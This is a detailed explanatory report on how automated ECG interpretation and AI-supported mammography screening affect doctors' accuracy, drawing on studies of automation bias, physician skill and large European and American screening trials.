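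Doctors judge the rhythm from the spacing of the beats and look for disease in the shape of each beat. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, so the P waves disappear and the beats come at irregular intervals. Clots can form in these chambers, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, which prevent clots but make bleeding more likely. In the most urgent kind of heart attack, a clot blocks an artery completely and the stretch between the spike and the T wave rises. Doctors call this an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI) and try to reopen the artery as fast as they can.

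Computers began interpreting ECGs in the early 1960s, according to Kors, a Dutch researcher who worked on such programs. He divides a program into two parts. The first removes interference, finds the waves and marks where each begins and ends. The second turns these measurements into a diagnosis, which traditional programs do by fixed rules. Under a simplified rule, a program might print "atrial fibrillation" when the beats are irregular and it has found no P waves. If a patient's trembling hides the P waves, the program can apply this rule correctly and still print the wrong rhythm.

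A doctor then has to check the printed diagnosis and correct any errors, a step called over-reading. Paul Kligfield, a cardiologist who studied the programs' rhythm errors, said that this check "remains mandatory", according to his hospital, NewYork-Presbyterian. He warned that the computer can miss atrial fibrillation or report it when it is absent. The diagnosis is usually on the page before the doctor starts reading, so most ECG reading resembles the concurrent mode of mammography software.

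*The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* reports that some researchers would have physicians read only the ECGs that the computer classes as abnormal, but it warns that this makes a wrong interpretation more likely. *Diagnostic accuracy of the PMcardio smartphone application* cites data from several settings suggesting that doctors can safely trust a computer reading of "normal".

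Missed heart attacks are the obvious worry. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes a study of 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital, in which a program recognised 58 of 100 STEMIs and raised no false alarms on the other 100 ECGs. On the STEMIs it missed, the program most often printed that the data quality was too poor or that the ECG was abnormal, and neither message would reassure a doctor.

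### Programs against cardiologists

In the classic comparison, *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreulima and colleagues, 1991), nine programs and eight cardiologists interpreted the ECGs of 1,220 people. Of these, 382 were controls, and the rest had thickened heart muscle (hypertrophy), damage from a heart attack (infarction) or both. Doctors had made each diagnosis without using the ECG, so neither the programs nor the cardiologists could score well merely by agreeing with other ECG readers.

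| Median result | Nine programs | Eight cardiologists |
|---|---|---|
| All cases correctly classified | 69.7% | 76.3% |
| Sensitivity, left-sided hypertrophy | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| Sensitivity, right-sided hypertrophy | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| Sensitivity, infarction at the front of the heart | 77.1% | 84.9% |
| Sensitivity, infarction at the bottom of the heart | 58.8% | 71.7% |

The cardiologists did better in every row, but the best programs nearly matched the best cardiologists. Typical cardiologists missed more than half of the cases of right-sided hypertrophy, presumably because the ECG often shows little sign of it. Some of the error in both columns therefore comes from the limits of the ECG, which better reading can't fix.

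These results are out of date. *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs* reports that the tested programs are no longer available and that some of them read a type of three-lead recording that hospitals no longer use.

In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025) compared 159,630 printouts from a widely used rule-based program with the final reports approved by doctors at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The doctors changed 31.3% of the printouts. They deleted 44.6% of the program's "anterior infarct" diagnoses and 32.0% of its "inferior infarct" diagnoses. The diagnosis they most often added was a prolonged QT interval, a slow electrical recovery of the heart that can set off a dangerous rhythm.

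The Cedars-Sinai figures show how doctors changed the printouts, and are at best a rough guide to how often the printouts were right. Chiu's team counted any difference in wording as a change, which exaggerates the program's errors. But the doctors had the printout available when they read, so any mistake they missed counts as a correct printout.

### Deep-learning readers

Deep-learning programs seem to be overtaking rule-based ones. Chiu and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' final reports matched deep-learning drafts more closely than drafts from the standard commercial program, and the deep-learning drafts needed fewer major corrections.

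Some comparisons appear to show software reading ECGs far more accurately than people. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings*, the app PMcardio correctly identified each of eight types of ECG in all 76 attempts. Health professionals scored 92% on a STEMI at the front of the heart, 86% on atrial fibrillation, 55% on atrial flutter (a related rhythm) and 38% on a blockage of the main left artery.

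But the app scored a perfect 76 on every type, and 76 is also the number of human answers, which suggests that the researchers may have run a small number of tracings through the app repeatedly. If so, the app got a few ECGs right many times, which is much weaker evidence than getting 608 different ECGs right. The app was also slower, taking 35 seconds to read a normal ECG, compared with about 25 for the professionals. An earlier test covered more than 12,000 cases, but the company that makes the app ran it.

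Deep learning also creates a problem for the rule that a doctor must confirm the diagnosis. According to Chiu and colleagues, newer models can estimate things that no doctor reads from an ECG, such as whether a patient whose rhythm is currently normal has atrial fibrillation at other times. A cardiologist can look at the waves and delete an incorrect "anterior infarct", but over-reading cannot catch errors in these newer predictions because the ECG shows nothing a doctor could check them against.

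### Right and wrong printouts

Many clinicians say they ignore the computer's printed diagnosis, but experiments suggest that this is difficult. In the interviews for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, clinicians called current programs "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and several had learned early in their training to ignore them.

In an early study in 2003, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti had 30 residents (doctors in training) interpret 23 ECGs with or without the computer's diagnosis. Its wrong diagnoses significantly influenced their readings.

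In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 110 residents a short case history and one ECG, with a wrong computer diagnosis for some residents and none for the others. The wrong diagnosis did not change how the residents interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the rest.

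Among the residents who thought the ECG showed ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle), 54% recommended the procedure with the wrong printout and 25% without it. Perhaps the computer's apparent agreement gave them the confidence to act. The experiment used a single ECG, so the size of the effect could differ with others. Still, studies that score only the reading can miss harmful effects on what doctors recommend.

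The largest experiment of this kind took place in Brno, Czech Republic. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017) recruited 30 fellows (doctors in specialist training), 15 in cardiology and 15 in other branches of internal medicine. Each fellow read the same 100 ECGs three times, four weeks apart. In one round, the ECGs had no proposed diagnosis. In another, each ECG had one proposed diagnosis, which the researchers had made wrong on half of them. In the last round, the fellows chose among four diagnoses, one of which was right.

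| Fellows | Accepted a correct proposal | Accepted a wrong proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 89.6% | 30.7% |
| Other specialties | 87.5% | 42.3% |

Out of 50 wrong proposals, a typical cardiology fellow accepted about 15 and a typical fellow from another specialty about 21. This gap could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Unlike in the mammography experiment with simulated AI ratings, the fellows also read every ECG unaided, and both groups did significantly worse with a wrong proposal than with none. Half of the fellows started with the unaided round and half with the single proposals, so practice does not explain why they did worse with wrong proposals.

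Even so, single proposals raised accuracy overall, although half of them were wrong, because correct ones helped more than wrong ones hurt. In the study's statistical model, a fellow's odds of reading an ECG correctly were 1.4 times as high with no proposal as with a wrong one, and 10.9 times as high with a correct proposal as with a wrong one.

If a fellow reads 55% of ECGs correctly alone, the odds of a correct reading are 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.22. A wrong proposal from the computer lowers the odds to 1.22 / 1.4 = 0.87, which is an accuracy of 47%. A correct proposal raises them to 0.87 × 10.9 = 9.5, or about 90%. The fellow loses 8 points when the computer is wrong and gains 35 when it is right, so on average the printout would help unless it was wrong about four times in five. This conversion is rough, since the model also accounts for experience and confidence. But it explains how printouts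 can regularly mislead these doctors and still make them more accurate on average, because they were often wrong on their own.

The fellows rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and it correlated only weakly with their accuracy (about 0.2). Wrong computer interpretations made cardiology fellows less sure of correct readings. Their average confidence in a correct reading was 7.8 when the computer was wrong, compared with 8.4 when it was right. They were also more confident than the other fellows when their own reading was dangerously wrong. Doctors who overrule the computer only when they feel certain will therefore not reliably overrule it at the right times.

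Novotny and colleagues recommend that machines print several possible diagnoses, because both groups did better with four proposals than with one of uncertain quality. They think having a choice makes doctors reason more deliberately. But the test favored the four proposals, because the right answer was always among them, which no real program can guarantee. The round with four proposals always came last, when the fellows had already seen every ECG twice.

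In a later study, *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (2023), Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues tested 892 people, from nurses and medical students to cardiology fellows. Participants read 30 ECGs without a computer report and then the same 30, in a new order, with one. Accuracy rose by 15.1% on average, with the largest gain among medical students (19.9%) and the smallest among cardiology fellows (10.9%). Reading time fell by 52 seconds per ECG. Participants had just read the same ECGs, which probably accounts for some of the time saved and perhaps some of the accuracy gain.

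### Patients treated for a rhythm they did not have

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented harm comes from false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation. In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) reread 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, then checked what had happened to the patients whose label was wrong. According to a summary in *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI advice in medicine, doctors had accepted the false diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary anticoagulants and drugs to control the rhythm.

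In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a Swedish study of primary care, the program was more accurate but doctors corrected a smaller share of its errors. The computer's diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or flutter was wrong for 89 of 988 patients (9%). The doctors left 36 of the 89 errors (40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients took anticoagulants they did not need.

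Both studies began with ECGs on which the computer had printed a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, so they could find only false diagnoses that doctors had accepted. Neither would include a patient whose atrial fibrillation was missed by both the computer and the doctor. Such patients go without anticoagulants and risk a stroke, so the harm from uncorrected printouts is probably larger than these figures.

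The studies also cannot separate automation bias from an inability to read the ECG, because the doctors never read the same ECGs without the printed diagnosis. A doctor who could not have recognised atrial fibrillation anyway has lost nothing by trusting the computer, which was right nine times out of ten in the Swedish data.

### How well doctors read ECGs alone

Many studies have tested how accurately doctors read ECGs unaided, and the results are poor. Cook, Oh and Pusic (2020) pooled 78 studies in *Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations*, with more than 10,000 participants according to NEJM Journal Watch. Before any training provided by the studies, medical students interpreted 42% of ECGs correctly, residents 56%, practising physicians 69%, and cardiologists and cardiology fellows 75%. After training, median accuracy across studies was still only 67%.

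The tests behind these averages were rather poor. According to JournalFeed's *How Accurate Is Your ECG Interpretation?*, researchers mostly made up their own tests, there is no standard set of ECGs, and a typical test had about ten questions. A doctor who reads 70% of ECGs correctly in the long run could score anywhere from 4 to 9 out of 10 on such a test by luck. Averaging over thousands of people removes most of that noise, but not the differences in difficulty between tests. If one team tests students on easy ECGs and another tests cardiologists on obscure ones, the gap in skill between them will look smaller than it is.

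Giving everyone the same test avoids this problem. Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023), in *ECG Interpretation Proficiency of Healthcare Professionals*, had 1,206 people interpret the same 30 ECGs. On average, they identified 56.4% of the findings and took 142 seconds per ECG. Cardiology fellows did best. Primary care physicians scored 58.1%, slightly below residents at 59.7%. Nurses scored 46.8%.

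Primary care doctors in Saudi Arabia also did poorly in a recent test reported in *Electrocardiogram Interpretation Competency of Primary Health Care Physicians*. They recognised atrial fibrillation and acute heart attacks most often, and normal ECGs were among those they recognised least. A doctor who cannot recognise a normal ECG cannot tell when the computer has raised a false alarm.

### How many ECGs a competent reader needs

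In 2001, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association recommended at least 500 supervised ECG interpretations to gain competence and 100 a year to keep it, based on expert opinion. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003) reviewed the research published since 1966 and found no evidence-based minimum for either purpose. It also found that misread ECGs seldom harmed patients, which makes it difficult to base a standard on patient outcomes.

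More recent data suggest that regular reading does matter. In *Predictors of ECG Interpretation Proficiency in Healthcare Professionals*, Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023) used the scores of the same 1,206 people to look for what good readers had in common. Those who interpreted more than ten ECGs a week scored 9.9 points higher than those who interpreted fewer, after adjustment for other factors. Physicians scored 9.0 points higher than non-physicians, and people with more than five hours of training scored 5.7 points higher than those with less. Years of clinical experience made no significant difference.

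By that measure the American minimum of 100 a year, about two a week, looks low. However, people who are good at reading ECGs probably choose jobs in which they read more of them, and cardiology fellows both read many ECGs and are taught how to read them. All the factors together explained less than a fifth of the variation in scores. The result fits the idea that practice maintains skill, but only a study that changed how many ECGs people read and then retested them could confirm it.

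### Did the printout cause the low scores?

The most direct test would compare doctors who work with computer-printed diagnoses to doctors who don't. Novotny and colleagues note that practically all modern ECG machines print a diagnosis, so this comparison may no longer be possible. It was possible in mammography because some clinics still didn't have the software when American researchers measured its effects.

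Another approach would be to compare generations of doctors by giving today's residents the same ECGs that residents interpreted before printouts became routine, and scoring them the same way. Neither Cook's averages nor the Kashou tests do this. Willems's cardiologists classified 76% of cases correctly in 1991, and cardiologists in Cook's review about 75%, but these figures can't show whether skill has changed because they measure different things. Willems's cardiologists were trying to match a diagnosis made without the ECG, whereas most of the tests in Cook's review relied on the consensus of experts who had read it. Programs were also already in wide use in 1991, so the earlier figure doesn't predate computer reading.

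The only long record of doctors' behaviour comes from Cedars-Sinai, and it shows them correcting the computer less and less.

| Period | Printouts that doctors changed | Printouts from the newest version of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | 42.2% | 0% |
| 2013–2014 | 30.9% | 0% |
| 2015–2016 | 47.6% | 0% |
| 2017–2018 | 39.4% | 0% |
| 2019–2020 | 21.7% | 14% |
| 2021–2022 | 25.6% | 51% |
| 2023 | 18.4% | 98% |

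Chiu and colleagues suggest that the program improved, so there was less to correct. That surely explains part of the fall, but it does not fit the timing well. The latest update cannot account for all of the largest fall, between 2017–2018 and 2019–2020, because the newest version still produced only 14% of the printouts. Even if doctors had changed none of those, they would have changed only about 25% of the printouts from older versions, down from 39% two years earlier.

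Doctors may have begun to trust the computer more, or different doctors may have been doing the reading. Eight physicians account for half of the sample, so if one who edits heavily retired in 2018, the editing rate would drop without anyone changing their habits. Chiu's team could not account for staff turnover. An unchanged report also doesn't show whether the doctor read the ECG carefully and agreed with the printout or barely looked at it.

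There is no clear pattern by experience either. Doctors with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of printouts, those with 16 to 23 years 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years 28.4%. Chiu and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors tend to scrutinise the computer's readings more, but the most senior group changed only slightly more printouts than the most junior. Younger doctors may also have done more of their reading in recent years, when everyone was editing less.

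A simpler explanation for the low scores is that many doctors never learned to read ECGs well. Medical students, who scored 42%, had no established skill for a computer to erode. Solano (2026) reports in *From Tracings to Thinking* that most trainee cardiologists in Britain rely on teaching themselves, with occasional feedback from seniors. *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* reports that there is no standard method of teaching ECG reading.

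Training does help. Solano cites a study in which British paediatricians raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 73.3% by using a structured teaching resource, regardless of their previous training. That is roughly what one would expect if they had never learned the material properly. Since people usually relearn a forgotten skill quickly, it also fits the possibility that they had learned it once and let it lapse. Both explanations can be true. A hospital whose machines print a diagnosis on every ECG may see less reason to set aside time for teaching residents to read ECGs without one, in which case the computer would have contributed to the limited teaching. There is no direct evidence that this happens, but it would be difficult to detect even if it were common.

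### Those who correct the printout and those who receive it

Cardiologists and general physicians use computer-read ECGs differently. A cardiologist who over-reads for a hospital may check dozens in a sitting for the computer's mistakes. A family doctor sees an ECG occasionally, with the computer's diagnosis already printed on it, and often has no specialist to consult. If relying on the computer erodes skill, the family doctor should lose more of it.

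Cardiologists and cardiology fellows scored 75% in Cook's review, against 69% for practising physicians in general. In Brno, the cardiology fellows outperformed the others with and without computer proposals, except when the proposal was correct, when both groups did equally well. Correct printouts hide differences in reading skill, so a clinic that checks only final diagnoses may not notice how much its doctors depend on the machine.

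But cardiologists also choose the field, train in it for years and see what became of their patients. Any of these could explain the gap even if the printout had no effect. One study, *Physician accuracy in interpreting potential ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction electrocardiograms*, tried to separate the effect of specialty from that of experience. After adjusting for experience, the researchers found that general cardiologists had practically the same odds of a correct reading as emergency physicians (odds ratio 0.97). Interventional cardiologists, who reopen blocked arteries, had slightly higher odds (1.24), but chance could explain that difference.

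Emergency physicians have to make decisions about such ECGs immediately, often before a specialist has seen them. Like other doctors, they see the computer's printed diagnosis, and they read these ECGs about as well as cardiologists with similar experience. Regularly having to make a diagnosis may therefore matter more for skill than whether the machine prints one.

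## What did the trials of AI-supported screening find?

In the European studies, screening with AI found more cancers than ordinary double reading, and in several of these studies radiologists also did far fewer readings. A study of American radiologists, who read mammograms without a second reader, found no clear benefit from AI. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in which AI replaced most second readings without a large rise in interval cancers. None of the researchers checked whether working with AI changed how radiologists read without it.

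### How the Swedish trial worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 declined to take part in a trial of AI-supported screening. A computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

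In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. Its makers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but in the trial 7.2% scored 10.

The radiologists saw the score before they opened an examination. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist switched them on at the end of the reading. MASAI therefore used the score in concurrent mode and the marks in second-reader mode. The program also labelled about 1% of examinations, the most suspicious ones, as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

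The same 16 radiologists read for both groups. Before each session they rolled a die, reading without AI on a 1 to 3 and with it on a 4 to 6. Most were very experienced, and 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

The table combines Hernström's figures with the trial's final results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results after two years of follow-up.

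| | Double reading without AI | AI-supported screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Human readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

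In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They recalled 83 more women and found cancer in 76 more. That is about one extra recall for each extra cancer, a far lower ratio than in Fenton's first study of CAD.

Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and nearly all of the other 23 were DCIS, the very early form that CAD also found more of. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, so AI seems to have found them earlier. But 33 of the 53 were grade I, which tends to grow most slowly, so some of these women might never have had symptoms. Sánchez points out that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

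### Fewer interval cancers, or just not many more?

Finding more cancers at screening is most useful if fewer dangerous ones appear afterwards, so the MASAI researchers made the interval cancer rate their main outcome. They designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design suits a labour-saving method, which can be worthwhile even if it only matches the old one.

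In MASAI, the non-inferiority margin was 20%, so the researchers had to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was less than 1.20 times the rate without it. They estimated a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just under 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the non-inferiority criterion.

The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. Because the confidence interval for the ratio includes 1, the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute difference of 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. In a group of 53,000 women, that is between 37 fewer interval cancers and 15 more.

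The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11. If AI does prevent 12% of interval cancers, a trial would need roughly a million women to have a good chance of detecting that effect.

Much of the publicity did not mention that the 12% reduction in interval cancers was nonsignificant. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* announced that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". An expert panel did call the reduction nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 cm or had spread further (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

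The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant (p = 0.031). It is tempting to take it as proof that AI prevented interval cancers, but most of it comes from elsewhere. Both figures follow from the counts of screen-detected and interval cancers:

- with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / (338 + 93) = 78.4%. About two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity would therefore have occurred without any reduction in interval cancers.

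In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group. Two large random groups should contain similar numbers of cancers, so about 65 in the double-reading group seem to have gone undiagnosed for two years, though chance may explain part of the gap. Some of these will presumably be found at the next screen, and others might never have caused harm. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team plans to study the next screening round.

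### How the Swedish radiologists treated the AI's scores

The radiologists were instructed to recall women whose examinations the program rated extra-high risk, but they recalled only 38.9% of them, overruling the program on about 400 of 655 examinations. If they had recalled all of these women, they would have recalled many more who were healthy.

The scores also influenced the radiologists, as the trial's designers intended. Hernström and colleagues write that they meant to introduce a "beneficial bias", in which low scores would make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms and high scores would make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. The published results don't show how well this worked, because they don't compare how radiologists read similar examinations with and without a score.

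Lång's team is now running the same program on the control group's mammograms to compare readings of low-risk and high-risk examinations between the two groups. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier mammogram.

### Germany's "normal" tag and safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger German study, PRAIM, which followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI for that examination. The software came from Vara, a Berlin company with which at least one of the researchers was affiliated.

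The viewer gave two kinds of help. It tagged the least suspicious 56.7% of examinations "normal" in the worklist, so the radiologist knew the AI's classification before opening them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing at first. If the radiologist judged one of these examinations normal, an alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net. The viewer showed no AI result for the remaining examinations.

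In the AI group, 3,959 examinations qualified for the safety net. The alert appeared on 2,233 of them because radiologists had already flagged the others. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts were followed by 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. This yield was far higher than that of CAD's marks.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim is probably too strong, because a second radiologist also read each examination and may have flagged some of the cancers without help. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts pointed to real cancers.

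After statistical adjustment, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a rise of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment more than doubled the rise, which was about 8% in the raw detection rates (6.4 with AI and 6.0 without). The recall rate was about the same, at 3.7% with AI and 3.8% without.

The results had to be adjusted because the radiologists had not chosen at random when to use AI. Some used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked some features, such as enlarging all four images at once. This moved cancers out of the AI group. Eisemann's team corrected for it by comparing examinations with the same AI rating and the same pair of readers, and several checks supported their method. Still, a result that depends this much on a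 correction is less secure than one from a randomised trial.

The extra cancers found in PRAIM also differed from those in MASAI. DCIS accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Eisemann's team had not yet counted interval cancers, so they could not calculate sensitivity.

### Sixteen seconds for a "normal" examination

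The AI viewer recorded how long radiologists spent on each examination. The median was 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds for those without an opinion and 99 seconds for those in the safety net.

The tag may have made radiologists hurry, and the viewer had a separate list that presented the "normal" examinations one after another for faster reading. But radiologists also read easy mammograms faster without AI, as the Oslo reading times show. The PRAIM researchers could not record reading times in the control group, so they cannot say how long the same examinations would have taken without the tag.

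The "normal" tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Among examinations tagged "normal", they found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 women in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The difference would be about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after safety-net alerts.

The hint is weak, because chance could nearly explain the difference and radiologists may have moved examinations that their usual software flagged as odd. They also recalled slightly more of these women in the AI group (1.2%) than in the control group (1.1%), which one wouldn't expect if they were passing the examinations without reading them carefully. But the radiologists who saw the tag did find fewer cancers among the women tagged as normal, and a follow-up of interval cancers could show whether they overlooked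 any.

### AI as an independent reader in Stockholm

MASAI's gain of 29% was much larger than that of ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study that tested AI as a replacement for one of the two readers. Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and her colleagues had two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm, then counted the cancers each combination had flagged. AuntMinnie reported the results in 2023.

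Two radiologists flagged 250 cancers, one radiologist with AI flagged 261, and the AI alone flagged 246. Together, the two radiologists and the AI flagged 269, including 19 that both radiologists missed and 23 that the AI missed. The trial did not count the cancers that all three missed.

According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the Stockholm radiologists read without the AI's result and saw it only at the consensus meeting. The study therefore measured how well AI complements unaided radiologists, but not how AI affects the way they read.

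Hernström and colleagues think this may partly explain why MASAI gained more. Their radiologists could see the AI's scores and marks while reading, and could use them to notice or reconsider findings. If this explanation is right, much of MASAI's benefit came from the AI's influence on radiologists. The two trials also used different software, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Before and after in Denmark and Baltimore

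The Capital Region of Denmark began using AI in November 2021 to decide which mammograms needed one reader and which needed two. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists’ Mammography Workload* describes how Andreas Lauritzen and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened before the change with 58,246 screened after it. After the change, about 70% of examinations went to a single reader, and radiologists found 12 more cancers and recalled 76 fewer healthy women per 10,000 screened.

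Because detection rose while false alarms fell, a lower criterion for recall cannot explain the change. However, other things may have changed between the two periods, and Lauritzen's team followed the women for only 180 days, too short a time to count most missed cancers. DCIS also made up a larger share of the cancers after AI was introduced. In an editorial, the American radiologists Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald recalled the disappointment over CAD and advised scepticism.

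Their caution looks reasonable given the 2026 Johns Hopkins study in Baltimore that Allegretto reported. Emily Ambinder and colleagues compared 21,630 women screened in 2022 and 2023 with 24,520 screened in 2024 and 2025, after the radiologists had started using a later version of the program tested in MASAI. In both periods, all the women had tomosynthesis and a single radiologist read each examination. With AI, the detection rate rose from 6.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 and the recall rate from 12.3% to 12.8%, but chance could explain both changes.

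The results can't exclude a gain from AI for American radiologists as large as MASAI's. By a rough calculation from the number of cancers, they are consistent with anything from about 17% fewer detections with AI to 30% more. Tomosynthesis already shows cancers that ordinary mammograms hide, so AI may have less to add.

The Johns Hopkins figures suggest that the radiologists made little use of the AI's low-risk ratings. They recalled 8.5% of the women it rated low-risk, about 1,280, and found eight cancers among them. The Swedish radiologists recalled only 2.1% of all the women in their AI group. American radiologists may be reluctant to rely on a low score because they may be sued for missing a cancer and have no second reader to catch it.

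Of the 171 cancers found in the AI period, radiologists found 15 that the AI missed, either because it rated the examination low-risk or because it marked the wrong place. The study could not count cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

### When nobody reads the low-risk mammograms

If cancers are rare enough among low-risk examinations, a programme could stop having radiologists read them. Eisemann's team calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if the AI had cleared every examination it tagged "normal" without a radiologist reading it. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recall would have fallen by 15%. The programme would have missed the few cancers that radiologists found among the tagged examinations.

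Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Córdoba, Spain, of 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. The researchers compared ordinary double reading with a strategy in which AI cleared low-risk examinations by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI strategy cut human reading by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recall also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%.

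On ordinary mammograms, cancer detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points, or about eight extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. With tomosynthesis, both stayed about the same.

The table puts the studies side by side. The Danish recall rates are the sums of the cancers found and the false alarms.

| | Human readers with AI | Cancers found per 1,000, without AI | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | Recall, without AI and with it | Change in human readings |
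|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | One or two | 5.0 | 6.4 | 1.9%, 2.1% | −44% |
| PRAIM, Germany (adjusted) | Two | 5.7 | 6.7 | 3.8%, 3.7% | None |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | One, with AI as the other reader | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4% lower with AI | About half, if adopted |
| Capital Region, Denmark | One or two | 7.0 | 8.2 | 3.1%, 2.5% | −33.5% |
| Johns Hopkins, United States | One | 6.7 | 7.0 | 12.3%, 12.8% | None |
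| Córdoba, Spain | None or two | 6.3 | 7.3 | 4.8%, 5.5% | −63.6% |

The rates from different countries are not comparable with one another, because the women's ages and the time between screens differ.

### The British trial

Britain has planned a much larger randomised trial, EDITH. When announcing it in February 2025, the government expected nearly 700,000 women to take part and hoped to learn whether AI could let one reader do the work of two. Allegretto's report on MASAI said MASAI was the only randomised trial with results as of late January 2026, so EDITH had published none by then.

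Women in England are screened every three years, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear and should help the researchers detect a real difference. It also means a long wait for results, since a woman screened in 2025 is not due again until 2028.

### Did anyone test the readers without AI?

No study measured radiologists' unaided reading both before they started using AI and after they had used it for a long time. But some radiologists read without AI during the studies, and MASAI came closest to providing a useful record of that reading.

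MASAI's radiologists read without AI in about half of their sessions over roughly 20 months. Hernström's paper reports only the radiologists' combined results, but an earlier analysis allows a rough comparison over time. Sánchez notes that the detection rate among the first 80,033 women was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. Subtracting those women from the full trial gives rates of about 7.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.5 without it for the last 26,000 or so.

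Hernström and colleagues suggest that the benefit grew because radiologists got used to the AI and perhaps came to trust it more. They do not discuss the fall in the control group's detection rate. A decline in unaided skill could have caused it, but so, easily, could chance. The later control group had about 58 screen-detected cancers, compared with about 66 expected at the earlier rate.

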